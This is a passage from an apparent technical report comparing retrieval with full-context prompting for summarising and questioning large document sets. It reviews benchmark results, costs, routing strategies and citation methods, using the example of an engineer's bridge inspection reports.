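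Retrieval did well on the news collections, even though the researchers searched with the phrase "Generate a summary of the document" when a request named no topic. That phrase resembles no article in particular, but all the articles in a set are about the same event, and WCEP repeats the main facts many times. WCEP's sets are also short, at about 47,000 tokens each. The retrieval limit let through roughly two thirds of the text, so a poor search could do little harm. These results therefore don't show that retrieval can summarise a varied archive without a topic.

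The average set in Background is around 250,000 tokens, and the researchers cut every input to 128,000 before applying any of the four methods. "Full context" is therefore not quite accurate here either, because all four worked from about half of the articles' text.

The staged methods' summaries contained much more of the expected content at their best intermediate stage than at the end, and often more than the full-context summaries. The hierarchical method tended to drop names and numbers as it merged summaries. The incremental method often included an important fact and then dropped it while processing less important documents.

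A human comparison gave the same ranking as the scores. One of the researchers read four Llama 3.1 8B summaries for each of 62 requests, without knowing which method had produced each one, and could declare ties. The retrieval summary was among the best 45 times and among the worst 4 times, compared with 28 and 10 for full context. The hierarchical summary was among the worst 44 times.

### Why retrieval scored higher

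On the sets by Laban and colleagues, retrieval helped mostly by bringing more of the reference content into the summary. For Llama 3.1 70B, retrieval raised the share of reference content in the summary from 25% to 33%, while the share of the summary that matched the reference fell slightly, from 46% to 44%. This is further evidence that retrieval doesn't have to reduce coverage.

Summary length may account for some of the gain. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 148 words on average from the retrieved documents but only 106 from the full set, while the reference summaries averaged 185. Across all four models, the more a model's summaries grew with retrieval, the more expected content they gained. Command R's summaries didn't grow, and they gained no expected content. Pratapa and Mitamura saw no noticeable link between length and content across all their systems, so it is hard to say whether retrieval helped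 the models find more content or only led them to write longer summaries, which then covered more.

Irrelevant documents also lowered the larger Llama model's score more. When both models read only the relevant documents, the 70B version scored 41.8 and the 8B version 37.1. With the full set, the 70B version dropped to 31.1, below the smaller model's 33.9. A model's quality on short inputs is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will handle a hundred documents.

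In a preliminary run on the same sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the exception in the 2024 test, scored higher with retrieval (31.6) than with full context (29.2), like the other models. The two tests measure different things, and the second does not score citations, which were Gemini's strength in the first.

In their later study of how much to retrieve, Pratapa and Mitamura found that retrieval beat full context for all eleven of the Qwen, Llama and ProLong models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The advantage was only 0.8 to 1.8 points for the three models specially trained on very long texts, well below the gain for Qwen-2.5 72B. If such training keeps improving, the gap on content could close.

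### A million tokens of stories and meetings

In the tests so far, the full set was about the size of the 100 bridge reports. *MSRS* (Phanse, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two collections about ten times larger. One contains 1,138 chapters of science-fiction stories (962,000 tokens), and the other contains transcripts of 231 meetings (1.66 million tokens). People wrote the original questions and summaries. A language model then made the story questions specific enough to search with, and merged similar questions about different meetings into broader ones.

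Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question in 200 to 300 words after reading the whole collection, the results of a strong search, or only the documents known to be relevant. A judge model scored how well each summary matched the reference.

| Documents read | Stories | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| Search results | 70.6 | 45.4 |
| Relevant documents only | 76.7 | 56.0 |

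For the stories, retrieval beat long-context prompting by more than 9 points, even though its top eight chapters contained, on average, only 57% of those needed. Eight chapters come to about 7,000 tokens, less than 1% of the collection. With a collection this large, the difficulty of reading everything evidently lowered scores more than missing relevant chapters did.

The result for the meetings is much less clear. The transcripts didn't all fit in Gemini's context window, so the researchers kept only the first 4,800 tokens of each, which removed at least a third of the text. The search also did badly, with only 32% of the needed transcripts appearing in its top three results. The 1.5-point gap between the methods on 131 test questions could easily be due to chance, and both scored more than 10 points below the model's score with the right documents.

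Meetings are hard to search because many resemble each other. Of 137 meetings about designing a remote control, 131 mention buttons, 24 mention rubber buttons and 3 mention coloured buttons. The bridge reports could be hard to search for the same reason. Most of them probably mention water, but only a few mention water that freezes on a footway.

Summaries still had errors when models received only the relevant documents, as they would after a perfect search. Phanse and colleagues had annotators examine a small sample of 40 such summaries. Of GPT-4o's 20 meeting summaries, 12 lacked many minor details, 7 lacked many major ones, and 2 contained hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3's 20 story summaries were more complete. None lacked many major details and 8 lacked many minor ones, though 2 contained hallucinations.

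When given the relevant documents, models that reason before answering did much better than models that don't. GPT-5 scored 81.1 on stories and 60.8 on meetings, compared with 68.2 and 53.7 for GPT-4o. So an engineer who already has good search could still gain a lot from a better model.

### Court cases

Real legal files test some of what the synthetic sets leave out, since court documents refer to each other and important facts may appear only once. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 civil rights cases, most filed in 2025. The cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and legal experts had already summarised each one for a public website. The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' using a list of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement.

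All the models used full context, with the longest files cut to fit where necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Of the details it gave, 67% matched the expert summary, and it included 55% of the details the experts had given. For ten of the 12 models, the first figure was at least 10 points higher than the second, so they left out more than they got wrong. The models probably invented fewer details than these figures suggest, because a detail counted as wrong if the expert hadn't mentioned it, even if it was in the court documents.

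The omissions were concentrated in rare items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates, but between 0 and 0.12 on the three items about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and these usually appeared near the end of the file, whereas the names of the parties recur throughout. The 2024 test does not reveal such omissions because its points are repeated.

Most models scored lower on longer files. GPT-4.1, which has a million-token context window, fell from 57.9 on the shortest cases to 47.3 on the longest. GPT-5 rose from 52.6 to 55.4, but each length had only 20 cases. Some of the decline may come from the models' short summaries. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

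Dou and colleagues didn't compare summaries written with and without retrieval. They did compare ways of filling in the 26 items directly from the court documents:

| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole file, once for each item | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 |
| Let an agent search and read selected parts, one agent for each item | Qwen3 30B | 43.5 |
| Read the file in pieces and update the list | Qwen3 30B | 38.8 |

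The searching agents came within 3.4 points of full context with a much smaller model and 36% fewer tokens. Because the models differ, the table can't show which method is better. Reading in pieces found the most details because it skipped nothing, but early mistakes stayed in the list and lowered the score. Its list included 28 percentage points more of the expected details than summaries by the five best models did. Part of that difference may be due to length, since the list has no limit and a summary has to leave details out.

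### Medical documents

The same researchers tried the three methods on ten medical reviews of about 60,000 tokens, with a list of 29 items. The searching agents scored highest, at 39.5, and used 77% fewer tokens than full context. As with the court cases, their findings were more often correct than those of the other methods but less complete. Someone compiling a complete list of a drug's side effects might reasonably pay more for full context.

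In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. Most comments were positive. Here too, when the physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination was potentially dangerous because the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". The study evaluated a single tool, so it doesn't show whether retrieval or full context would have prevented this error.

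*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) and *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) directly compared the two methods on patient records, but both tested answers to questions instead of summaries.

### Repeating the test with a current model

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the newest model in these tests with summary scores for both methods. GPT-6 Astra finds passages in long prompts far more reliably than GPT-4o did, so it would probably score well above 16.2 for citations with full context. The size of the improvement is worth measuring, because finding a passage on request is easier than noticing every document that makes the same point.

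The data and scoring method from the 2024 test are public. Running all 92 requests through GPT-6 Astra at list price would cost about $86 with full context or $14 with 15,000 tokens of retrieved documents, plus output and the judge model. New document sets could also include some points that appear in only one document and others that conflict, to show how much of retrieval's advantage depended on documents repeating and agreeing with one another.

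## The two methods compared on questions that need several sources

Researchers have compared retrieval with full-context prompting more often on questions than on summaries. Most questions have one right answer, so they are easy to score, and a test can include thousands of them. In both tasks, a search or a model reading a long prompt must first find the evidence, and the model must then combine it. A search that misses one of the three facts behind an answer would probably miss it for a summary too.

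However, question-answering tests leave out two difficulties of summarising. The question determines what is relevant, so the model never has to choose which points to include. Omissions are also easier to detect in answers, because they often make the answer wrong or lead to a refusal, while a summary that lacks four of the seven drainage points can still read well. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) excludes summaries without a query because retrieval needs one. Question-answering tests are therefore better at showing how each method fails than at predicting which one writes the more complete summary.

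### News questions with two to four facts

The news questions that Banerjee and colleagues used are close to the engineer's problem, because each one needs two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages held at least one of those facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that required inference, the top ten held all the facts only 8% of the time.

The researchers then had three models answer 50 of the questions and cite the supporting lines. For full-context prompting, each prompt contained every article with a needed fact plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. For retrieval, the models read the top passages from a search of all 609 articles.

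| Passages retrieved | Questions with every needed fact in the prompt | GPT-5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | Gemini 3 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% | 68% | 62% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| None (full context) | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

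The researchers put the needed articles in the long prompt themselves, while the search had to find them among 1.2 million tokens, more than GPT-6 Astra's context window can hold. The long prompt's lead of 26 to 34 points over ten retrieved passages therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding the evidence, and Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating it as a difference between the methods themselves. It is closer to what an engineer would gain from a long prompt if someone had already picked out the right reports.

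With 200 passages, the retrieval prompt was nearly as long as the full-context one and usually contained all the evidence. The gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points, or about four to six questions, which could be chance for any one model. But on a larger sample of 200 questions, GLM-5.2 still scored 74% with 200 passages and 88.5% with full context, a difference well outside the margin of error of 6 or 7 points. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no gap (52% and 54%). GLM-5.2 may have done worse with retrieval because the 200 passages were the closest matches to the question, while the 20 extra articles in the full-context prompt were chosen at random and so were easier to ignore.

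The models also answered many questions correctly without all the evidence. With ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, although only 28% of the prompts contained every needed fact. The other correct answers must have relied on partial evidence, knowledge from training or luck.

### The same 11 papers for both methods

A second test by Banerjee and colleagues gave both methods the same material. Each question concerned one research paper, which the researchers mixed with ten others from the same field. The question identified the paper as a colleague might, by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. A judge model, GPT-5, gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. These are the results for the 38 questions that the papers could answer:

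| Model | Score, full context | Score, best retrieval version | Refusals, full context | Refusals, plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 13% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 13% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 16% | 40% |

Full context scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than retrieval, equivalent to two to five questions. Each lead is small, but full context was ahead with all five models, and it led by 0.07 to 0.24 with three open-weight models on 150 answerable questions. Both methods used the same papers, but retrieval supplied only three paragraphs, so the amount of text differed. Retrieving more paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

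Retrieval struggled largely because paragraphs were indexed without their paper's title, so a search for "the Winograd Schemas paper" had little to match. In a harder search across about 281 papers, adding the title to each paragraph before indexing raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61%. Scores on answerable questions rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for four models and by 0.03 for the fifth. Full context still scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher, although it again had the advantage of searching only 11 papers, all of them in the prompt.

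Refusal rates are high because when the search misses the right paragraph, the model receives only irrelevant ones and reasonably declines to answer. Declining was correct on the 12 questions that could not be answered from the papers, and there GPT-5 scored 0.58 with the better retrieval version but 0.08 with full context. Averaged over all 50 questions, GPT-5 therefore seemed to do better with retrieval (0.55) than with full context (0.48). A test with fewer unanswerable questions would have reversed that ranking.

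For the bridge reports, this means "No findings on this topic" is weaker evidence after a search than after a full reading. An engineer who gets that reply from a retrieval system should search again using different words before believing it. But if the reports don't discuss earthquakes, retrieval makes an invented summary of earthquake damage less likely.

### Right answers with half the evidence

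Full-context prompting also had a serious weakness in the news test, where the models typically cited only one part of the evidence. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it gave a correct answer and cited every needed line for only 28%. Gemini 3 Flash also did both for 28% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only 8%.

Comparing the two methods on this measure is misleading. Retrieval seemed to do about as well or better, with 26% to 34% at four passages, but only 14% of those prompts contained all the evidence. The scoring apparently did not penalize the model for omitting a fact that the search missed, because the prompt had no line to cite for it.

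Banerjee and colleagues studied this problem by hiding two sentences in long passages from books. One sentence might mention that Stuart is vegan, and the other that brandade is a fish dish. The model had to name the character who cannot eat brandade and cite both sentences.

| Model | Cited the sentence about the person | Cited the sentence about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
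| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have left out the second sentence because their training already covered what brandade contains. A reader who doesn't know the dish would follow the citation and find nothing about fish. In the drainage summary, the claim that inspectors disagree about how often to clear the drains needs a citation to at least one report from each side, and a model that cites only report 9 gives the reader evidence for only one side.

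The researchers also replaced the second sentence with a false one, such as a statement that falafel contains minced lamb. A faithful answer must still follow the documents. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly still gave the expected answer, though they cited the evidence less completely. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Claude Sonnet models did much worse than they had with true sentences.

Asking for citations can change the answers. In the news test, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy with full context from 68% to 82%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 75% to 54% and the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's from 75.5% to about 48%. With a weak model, it may be safer to ask for the findings first and the citations in a separate step.

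### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, reviewed nine studies and found that their conclusions contradicted each other. Some studies favoured full context in nearly every setting, while others found that good retrieval could beat it. Differences in the studies' conditions explain most of the contradictions.

One of the largest differences between studies is how much retrieved text the model receives. Two groups tested GPT-4o on the same 229 multiple-choice questions about long novels. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* reported 41% correct answers with five 300-word passages and 76% with full context. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, supplied 30,000 tokens of passages, and GPT-4o answered 93% correctly. The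 groups used different versions of GPT-4o and different search models, but the most likely explanation for the higher score with retrieval is that the model received fifteen times as much retrieved text.

The order of the passages also mattered. Accuracy was 88% when the same 30,000 tokens were ranked by similarity instead of kept in their original order. Adding more text stopped helping beyond about 30,000 tokens.

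The 76% for full context was also too low, because GPT-4o never read the full novels. The novels average 184,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, point out that the usual procedure for this test cuts the middle out of any text that is too long, which may remove the answer. They had the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B read each long novel in several parts and vote on the answer. It scored 88% this way and 68% on the shortened novels.

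Other tests used texts so short that the two methods barely differed. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, the papers in one popular dataset average 4,912 tokens, so a search that returns 20 passages of 300 tokens would retrieve more text than an average paper contains. On stories of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, Laitenberger and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best with the complete text, at 91%. The 100 bridge reports are more than ten times as long as those stories, so this result has little bearing on them.

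Search quality can matter more than the choice between similar models. Li, Cao and colleagues tested six search methods with GPT-4o on about 1,560 questions. Accuracy was 20% with keyword search, 22% with OpenAI embeddings and 38.5% with RAPTOR. RAPTOR groups related passages and has a model summarise each group, so that a search can return either summaries or passages. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of the three methods they retested.

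However, Laitenberger and colleagues found that plain passages consistently beat RAPTOR's mixture of passages and summaries when each method had the same number of tokens and the same embedding model. The summaries are therefore unlikely to explain all of RAPTOR's lead in the other study, and differences in the amount of text or in the embeddings may account for some of it. Before building a tree of summaries, it is worth trying more plain passages.

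### Stronger models and longer texts

Full context suits strong models better than weak ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, ran models from the Qwen3 family on questions from *LaRA*, which concern novels, financial reports and sets of related papers. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4, for models answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | Full context | Retrieval |
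|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.46 | 3.32 |

The smallest model gained most from retrieval, and the two largest did better with the full text than with retrieval. Size may not be the only reason, since the two largest were updated versions from July 2025.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. With texts of about 128,000 tokens, retrieval improved Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy by 38 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 6, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did better with full context. Averaged over all the models, full context led by 2.4 points at 32,000 tokens but trailed by 3.7 at 128,000.

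*LongBench v2* (2024) gives similar results for harder questions. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than with the full 128,000, and GLM-4-Plus also did better with the shorter prompt. GPT-4o did best without retrieval, though by only 0.6 points. A study will therefore tend to favour retrieval if it tests mainly small open models and full context if it tests leading commercial ones.

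These results seem to conflict with the summary tests by Laban and colleagues, in which a good reranker helped GPT-4o and most of the other models. But the biggest gains in the summary tests were in citations, which none of these question tests scored. Each planted point in the summary tests also had several correct documents to cite, while a model answering a question needs only enough evidence for one answer.

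### Kinds of source and question

Li, Cao and colleagues collected 19,188 questions from 12 datasets and removed those that GPT-4o could answer from memory. They tested both methods with the same model, apparently GPT-4o, on the remaining 13,628. It answered 56.3% correctly with full context and 49.0% with RAPTOR retrieval. It answered 2,287 questions correctly only with full context and 1,294 only with retrieval, so replacing either method with the other would lose some correct answers.

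| Source of the questions | Number | Full context | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | 1,113 | 79% | 65% |
| Several Wikipedia articles (2WikiMultihopQA) | 1,036 | 57% | 42% |
| Several Wikipedia articles (MuSiQue) | 1,663 | 49% | 40% |
| Stories (QuALITY) | 2,725 | 84% | 75% |
| Research papers (QASPER) | 2,674 | 33% | 32% |
| Dialogues about documents (MultiDoc2Dial) | 158 | 9% | 24% |

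The three Wikipedia datasets are the most relevant to summaries because their questions draw on several articles. Full context scored 9 to 16 points higher than retrieval on each, but the researchers caution that the test may be unfair to retrieval. The long Wikipedia texts consist of a few useful passages padded with unrelated ones. The people who assembled them had already done part of the search, and dividing the texts again for retrieval can split the useful passages.

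Retrieval did better than full context on dialogues and nearly as well on research papers, perhaps because conversational turns and headed sections are easy units to search. But retrieval led on dialogues only under strict scoring. When the researchers also compared partly correct answers, full context had the better answer for 65 questions and retrieval for 58. Inspection reports usually have headed sections, which should help retrieval if the system splits the reports by section.

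The methods also made different mistakes. Retrieval most often failed by not finding the evidence, and the model then declined to answer. When the model made mistakes with full context, it had usually found the right sentence but misread the question. For example, when asked where a character in a novel lost his wealth, it answered "In gambling" instead of "Paris".

Li, Zhang and colleagues sorted their questions by task. The methods were about equal when a question needed one specific detail. Full context did better at reasoning and at comparing parts of a text, while retrieval did better at declining questions that the text did not answer. Comparison is the closest of these tasks to summarising many documents, so the result somewhat supports using full context with strong models. The result on declining questions agrees with the findings of Banerjee and colleagues.

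Small changes in a question's wording can also reverse which method scores higher. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* describes a task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find a passkey in irrelevant text. For the question "What is the passkey?", retrieval scored 80% and full context 65%. When the researchers asked for "the special token hidden inside the texts" instead, retrieval fell to 5%, while full context scored 69%. The search could no longer match the word "passkey", but a model given the full text could still identify the passkey from the description. Retrieval could fail in the same way if an engineer asks about "water problems" and the inspectors wrote about "ponding".

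### Choosing a method for each request

Each method answers some questions that the other misses, so a system can choose between them for each request. Self-Route, introduced in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, tries retrieval first. The model receives five passages and must either answer or write "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it tries again with the full text.

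| Model | Full context | Retrieval | Self-Route | Self-Route's tokens as a share of full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 39% |

These scores are averages across nine datasets. Self-Route saved money because the two methods gave identical answers to 63% of the questions, so the full text was often unnecessary. Retrieving more passages made each attempt more expensive but reduced the number of second attempts. Of the amounts tested with Gemini 1.5 Pro, five passages gave the lowest total cost.

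Self-Route is much less suitable for summaries, because a model can write one from only some of the evidence. One of the nine datasets contains requests for summaries of particular topics in meetings. GPT-4o judged 92% of these requests answerable from five passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 93.5% answerable. If five passages cover three of the seven drainage points, the model can write a plausible summary with no indication that it needs more passages. A better check would be to retrieve twice as many passages and see whether new points appear.

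Pre-Route, the system of Chen and colleagues, chooses before any search takes place. A routing model reads the request, the title, type and length of the document, and its opening lines. It also receives the name of the model that will answer and the search settings. Following written guidelines, it considers how scattered the needed information is likely to be, whether the text fits the context window and whether a search could find enough, and then picks a method. With Qwen3 235B both choosing the method and answering the questions, the results were:

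| Strategy | Answer score (0–4) | Questions sent to full context | Best choice made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieval | 3.32 | 0% | 66% |
| Always full context | 3.46 | 100% | 34% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41% | 56% |
| Pre-Route | 3.47 | 29% | 72% |

In the last column, the best choice is full context if it gives a better answer than retrieval, and otherwise retrieval, because it costs less. Pre-Route matched the quality of full context while using it for fewer than a third of the questions. Still, it made the best choice only 6 percentage points more often than a system that always used retrieval.

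With the same model, Pre-Route scored 0.49 and Self-Route 0.46 on *LongBench v2*, which was not used to develop the guidelines. Pre-Route again used full context less often. With DeepSeek-R1 as the answering model, Pre-Route scored 0.55 and Self-Route 0.54, but Pre-Route used full context slightly more often.

Both tests used questions about one text at a time, so the title and length varied between questions. An engineer who keeps asking about the same 100 bridge reports would give the routing model the same description every time, and only the request would change. A simple rule based on the request, such as using full context whenever the request names no topic, might then do almost as well as the routing model.

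### The cost of ten requests

Chen and colleagues express the average cost of a request as

cost = routing cost + p × full-context cost + (1 − p) × retrieval cost

where p is the share of requests that go to full context. Self-Route has no separate routing step but pays for retrieval every time, so its cost is the retrieval cost plus p × the full-context cost. Routing is cheap. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on the decisions of larger ones, it cost $0.00016 a request, compared with $0.028 for Qwen3 235B to read 100,000 tokens.

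Suppose the engineer sends GPT-6 Astra ten requests about the 100 reports, on topics such as drainage, paintwork and bearings. At list price, reading the full set costs $1.00 and reading 30,000 retrieved tokens costs $0.30. Many providers charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because they can reuse the stored processing (a cache). The last column of the next table assumes that reused text costs a tenth of the normal price and that storing it is free. Actual discounts differ, so a real budget should use the provider's current prices. The table also assumes that both routing systems send three of the ten requests to full context, and it excludes the cost of output, search and the routing model.

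| Method | Ten requests, no reuse | Ten requests, with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | $10.00 | $1.90 |
| Retrieval, 30,000 tokens | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Retrieval, 5,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Self-Route, 30,000 tokens | $6.00 | $4.20 |
| Pre-Route, 30,000 tokens | $5.10 | $3.30 |

With reuse, the first full reading costs $1.00 and the other nine cost $0.10 each. Retrieval gains almost nothing from reuse because each request brings up different reports. Under these assumptions, full context becomes cheaper than retrieving 30,000 tokens from the fifth request onwards, and both routing systems cost more than reading everything. Over ten requests, full context stays cheaper as long as reused text costs less than about 22% of the normal price. At half price, the ten requests would cost $5.50, and retrieval would be cheaper again.

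Reuse only works if the start of the prompt stays identical, so the reports have to come first, in the same order every time, and the request last. Repeating the request before the first report can help a model keep track of its task, but it would make the start of every prompt different and cancel the discount. Shuffling the reports to test for position bias would also cancel it. Stored text expires, so the engineer should send the ten requests close together.

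For a set of this size, these cost differences are small compared with the roughly $350 cost of having a person check 60 claims. Full context would be worth the extra dollar per request if it prevented even a few errors that someone would otherwise have to find and correct, and retrieval would likewise be worth its cost if it gave better citations.

Cost matters much more for large archives. Phanse and colleagues used 962,000 tokens of stories, which would cost about $19 per request to read at GPT-6 Astra's doubled price for very long prompts. Ten requests would cost about $192 without reuse and $37 with it, compared with $3 in total if each request retrieved 30,000 tokens instead.

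## Attaching citations that support the claim

Whether a model reads 30 bridge reports or all 100, it still has to match each line of its summary to the reports that support it. Models can find a point and then fail to match it to its sources, as GPT-4o often did when it read the full document sets of Laban and colleagues. How well citations support the claims depends partly on whether the system looks for evidence before, during or after writing.

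### Three procedures for one sentence

Suppose that report 28 contains the words "the 75 mm drainpipes overflowed in heavy rain" and report 6 contains "standing water froze on the footway". The engineer's summary should have this line:

> Drainpipes 75 mm wide overflow in heavy rain (report 28), and standing water freezes on the footways (report 6).

The simplest procedure is to cite while writing. The model generates the text and the report numbers together, from left to right. When it reaches "heavy rain", it has to pick out the report that mentioned the overflow, and it writes 28. This takes only one request, but nothing checks that 28 is the right report.

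A system can also write first and find the sources afterwards. The model writes the sentence without citations. A program then splits it into two claims, one about the overflow and one about the ice, and searches the reports for each. A model reads the best matches and keeps the ones that support the claim. This search may find reports 4, 44, 71 and 86, which also mention the overflow. However, if the model invented a claim, the search will still return the closest passages, and a careless check could accept one as support.

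Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, select the evidence before writing anything:

1. The model copies the relevant words out of the reports. A program looks for each extract in the originals and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model groups the extracts that belong in one sentence, here the overflow from report 28 and the ice from report 6.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text flows. The extracts in the group become the citations.

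The engineer can then check the sentence against two short extracts instead of two reports. In a test on news summaries with an early Gemini model, the extracts averaged 75 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 for a version that cited whole documents while writing. People took 22 seconds to check with the extracts and 47 with the documents.

The extracts fully supported 79.9% of the sentences, while the whole documents supported 89.3%. That comparison favours whole documents, since a longer text is more likely to contain every detail. When the same researchers tested answers to questions, the extracts did better, at 94.4% against 87.6%. Of 109 examined sentences that lacked full support, about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence or an adjacent one. The model had the surrounding text in its prompt while writing, so it could easily pick up a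 detail from outside the extract. Showing the reader a sentence on either side would fix many of these cases. A stricter system could give the writing step only the selected sentences, each with its bridge and date.

### Citing during or after the writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two procedures on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for all but one method. It defines "coverage" as the share of the known correct citations that appear in a response, not the share of expected points, and "correctness" as the F1 of citation precision and recall. The table shows the results, in percent, for the versions with a search step.

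| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 34.0 | 62.0 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 57.7 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80.2 | 81.4 | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 70.2 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 67.1 |

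Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on every dataset, but lower correctness on three of the four. The tradeoff was sharpest among the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where one that cited while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, and one that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since on ALCE the elaborate method that cited afterwards scored about twice as high on both measures as the one that cited while writing.

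Two librarians also judged 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. Every claim had adequate support in 78% of the responses with citations added after writing, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes work, and during writing where precision matters most.

Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They define coverage and citation recall in almost the same words, but citing afterwards on LongBench-Cite scores 78% on one and 9% on the other. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88% for correctness without a search and 34% with one, yet the researchers conclude that search improves citations most. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, because a separate search can find sources that the model missed while writing. Its size is much less certain, and the model is small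 and dates from 2024.

An engineer who has to grit every icy bridge should probably both have the model cite reports as it writes and search again afterwards for more reports that support each line.

### Why shorter prompts make citing easier

To fully cite a seven-line summary of 100 reports, a model in effect has to check whether each report supports each line, which makes 700 pairs. With 16 reports in the prompt, there are only 112 pairs to check and fewer similar reports to mix up.

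Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, tested the effect of length directly. Their benchmark has 2,080 examples from 11 tasks, with inputs of up to 48,000 tokens. They split each input into numbered passages, asked the model to cite passage numbers, and had a small checker decide whether the passages supported each statement. For one part of the test, they kept the same documents and requests but added different amounts of unrelated text. These are the citation F1 scores for summaries of government reports:

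| Model | Up to 8,000 tokens | 8,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 48.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6 | 43.6 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 38.3 | 18.5 |

The three models cited equally well with short inputs, but the two Llama models lost about two thirds of their citation score with long ones. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the summaries and the reference texts, fell by only 2 to 5 points. It is a crude measure, but the summaries evidently declined much less than their citations did, so a reader who judged by the text alone would have seen little sign of the problem.

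Retrieval reversed some of the loss. On questions that need several Wikipedia articles, Tang and colleagues replaced about 28,000 tokens of input with the 32 best-matching passages, about 5,300 tokens. Citation F1 rose from 54.9 to 62.2 for the 70B model and from 40.8 to 49.8 for the 8B model. But the 70B model's answer recall fell from 85.4 to 81.1, presumably because the search missed some of the evidence.

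### Training and interfaces for long inputs

In 2024, small models could barely cite from a long input without special training. For *LongCite*, researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI built 44,600 training examples by adding citations to finished answers. A model wrote a question and answer about a long text, a search found passages that matched the answer, and the model picked the supporting sentences from each passage. The researchers then trained two small models on these examples to cite individual sentences as they write.

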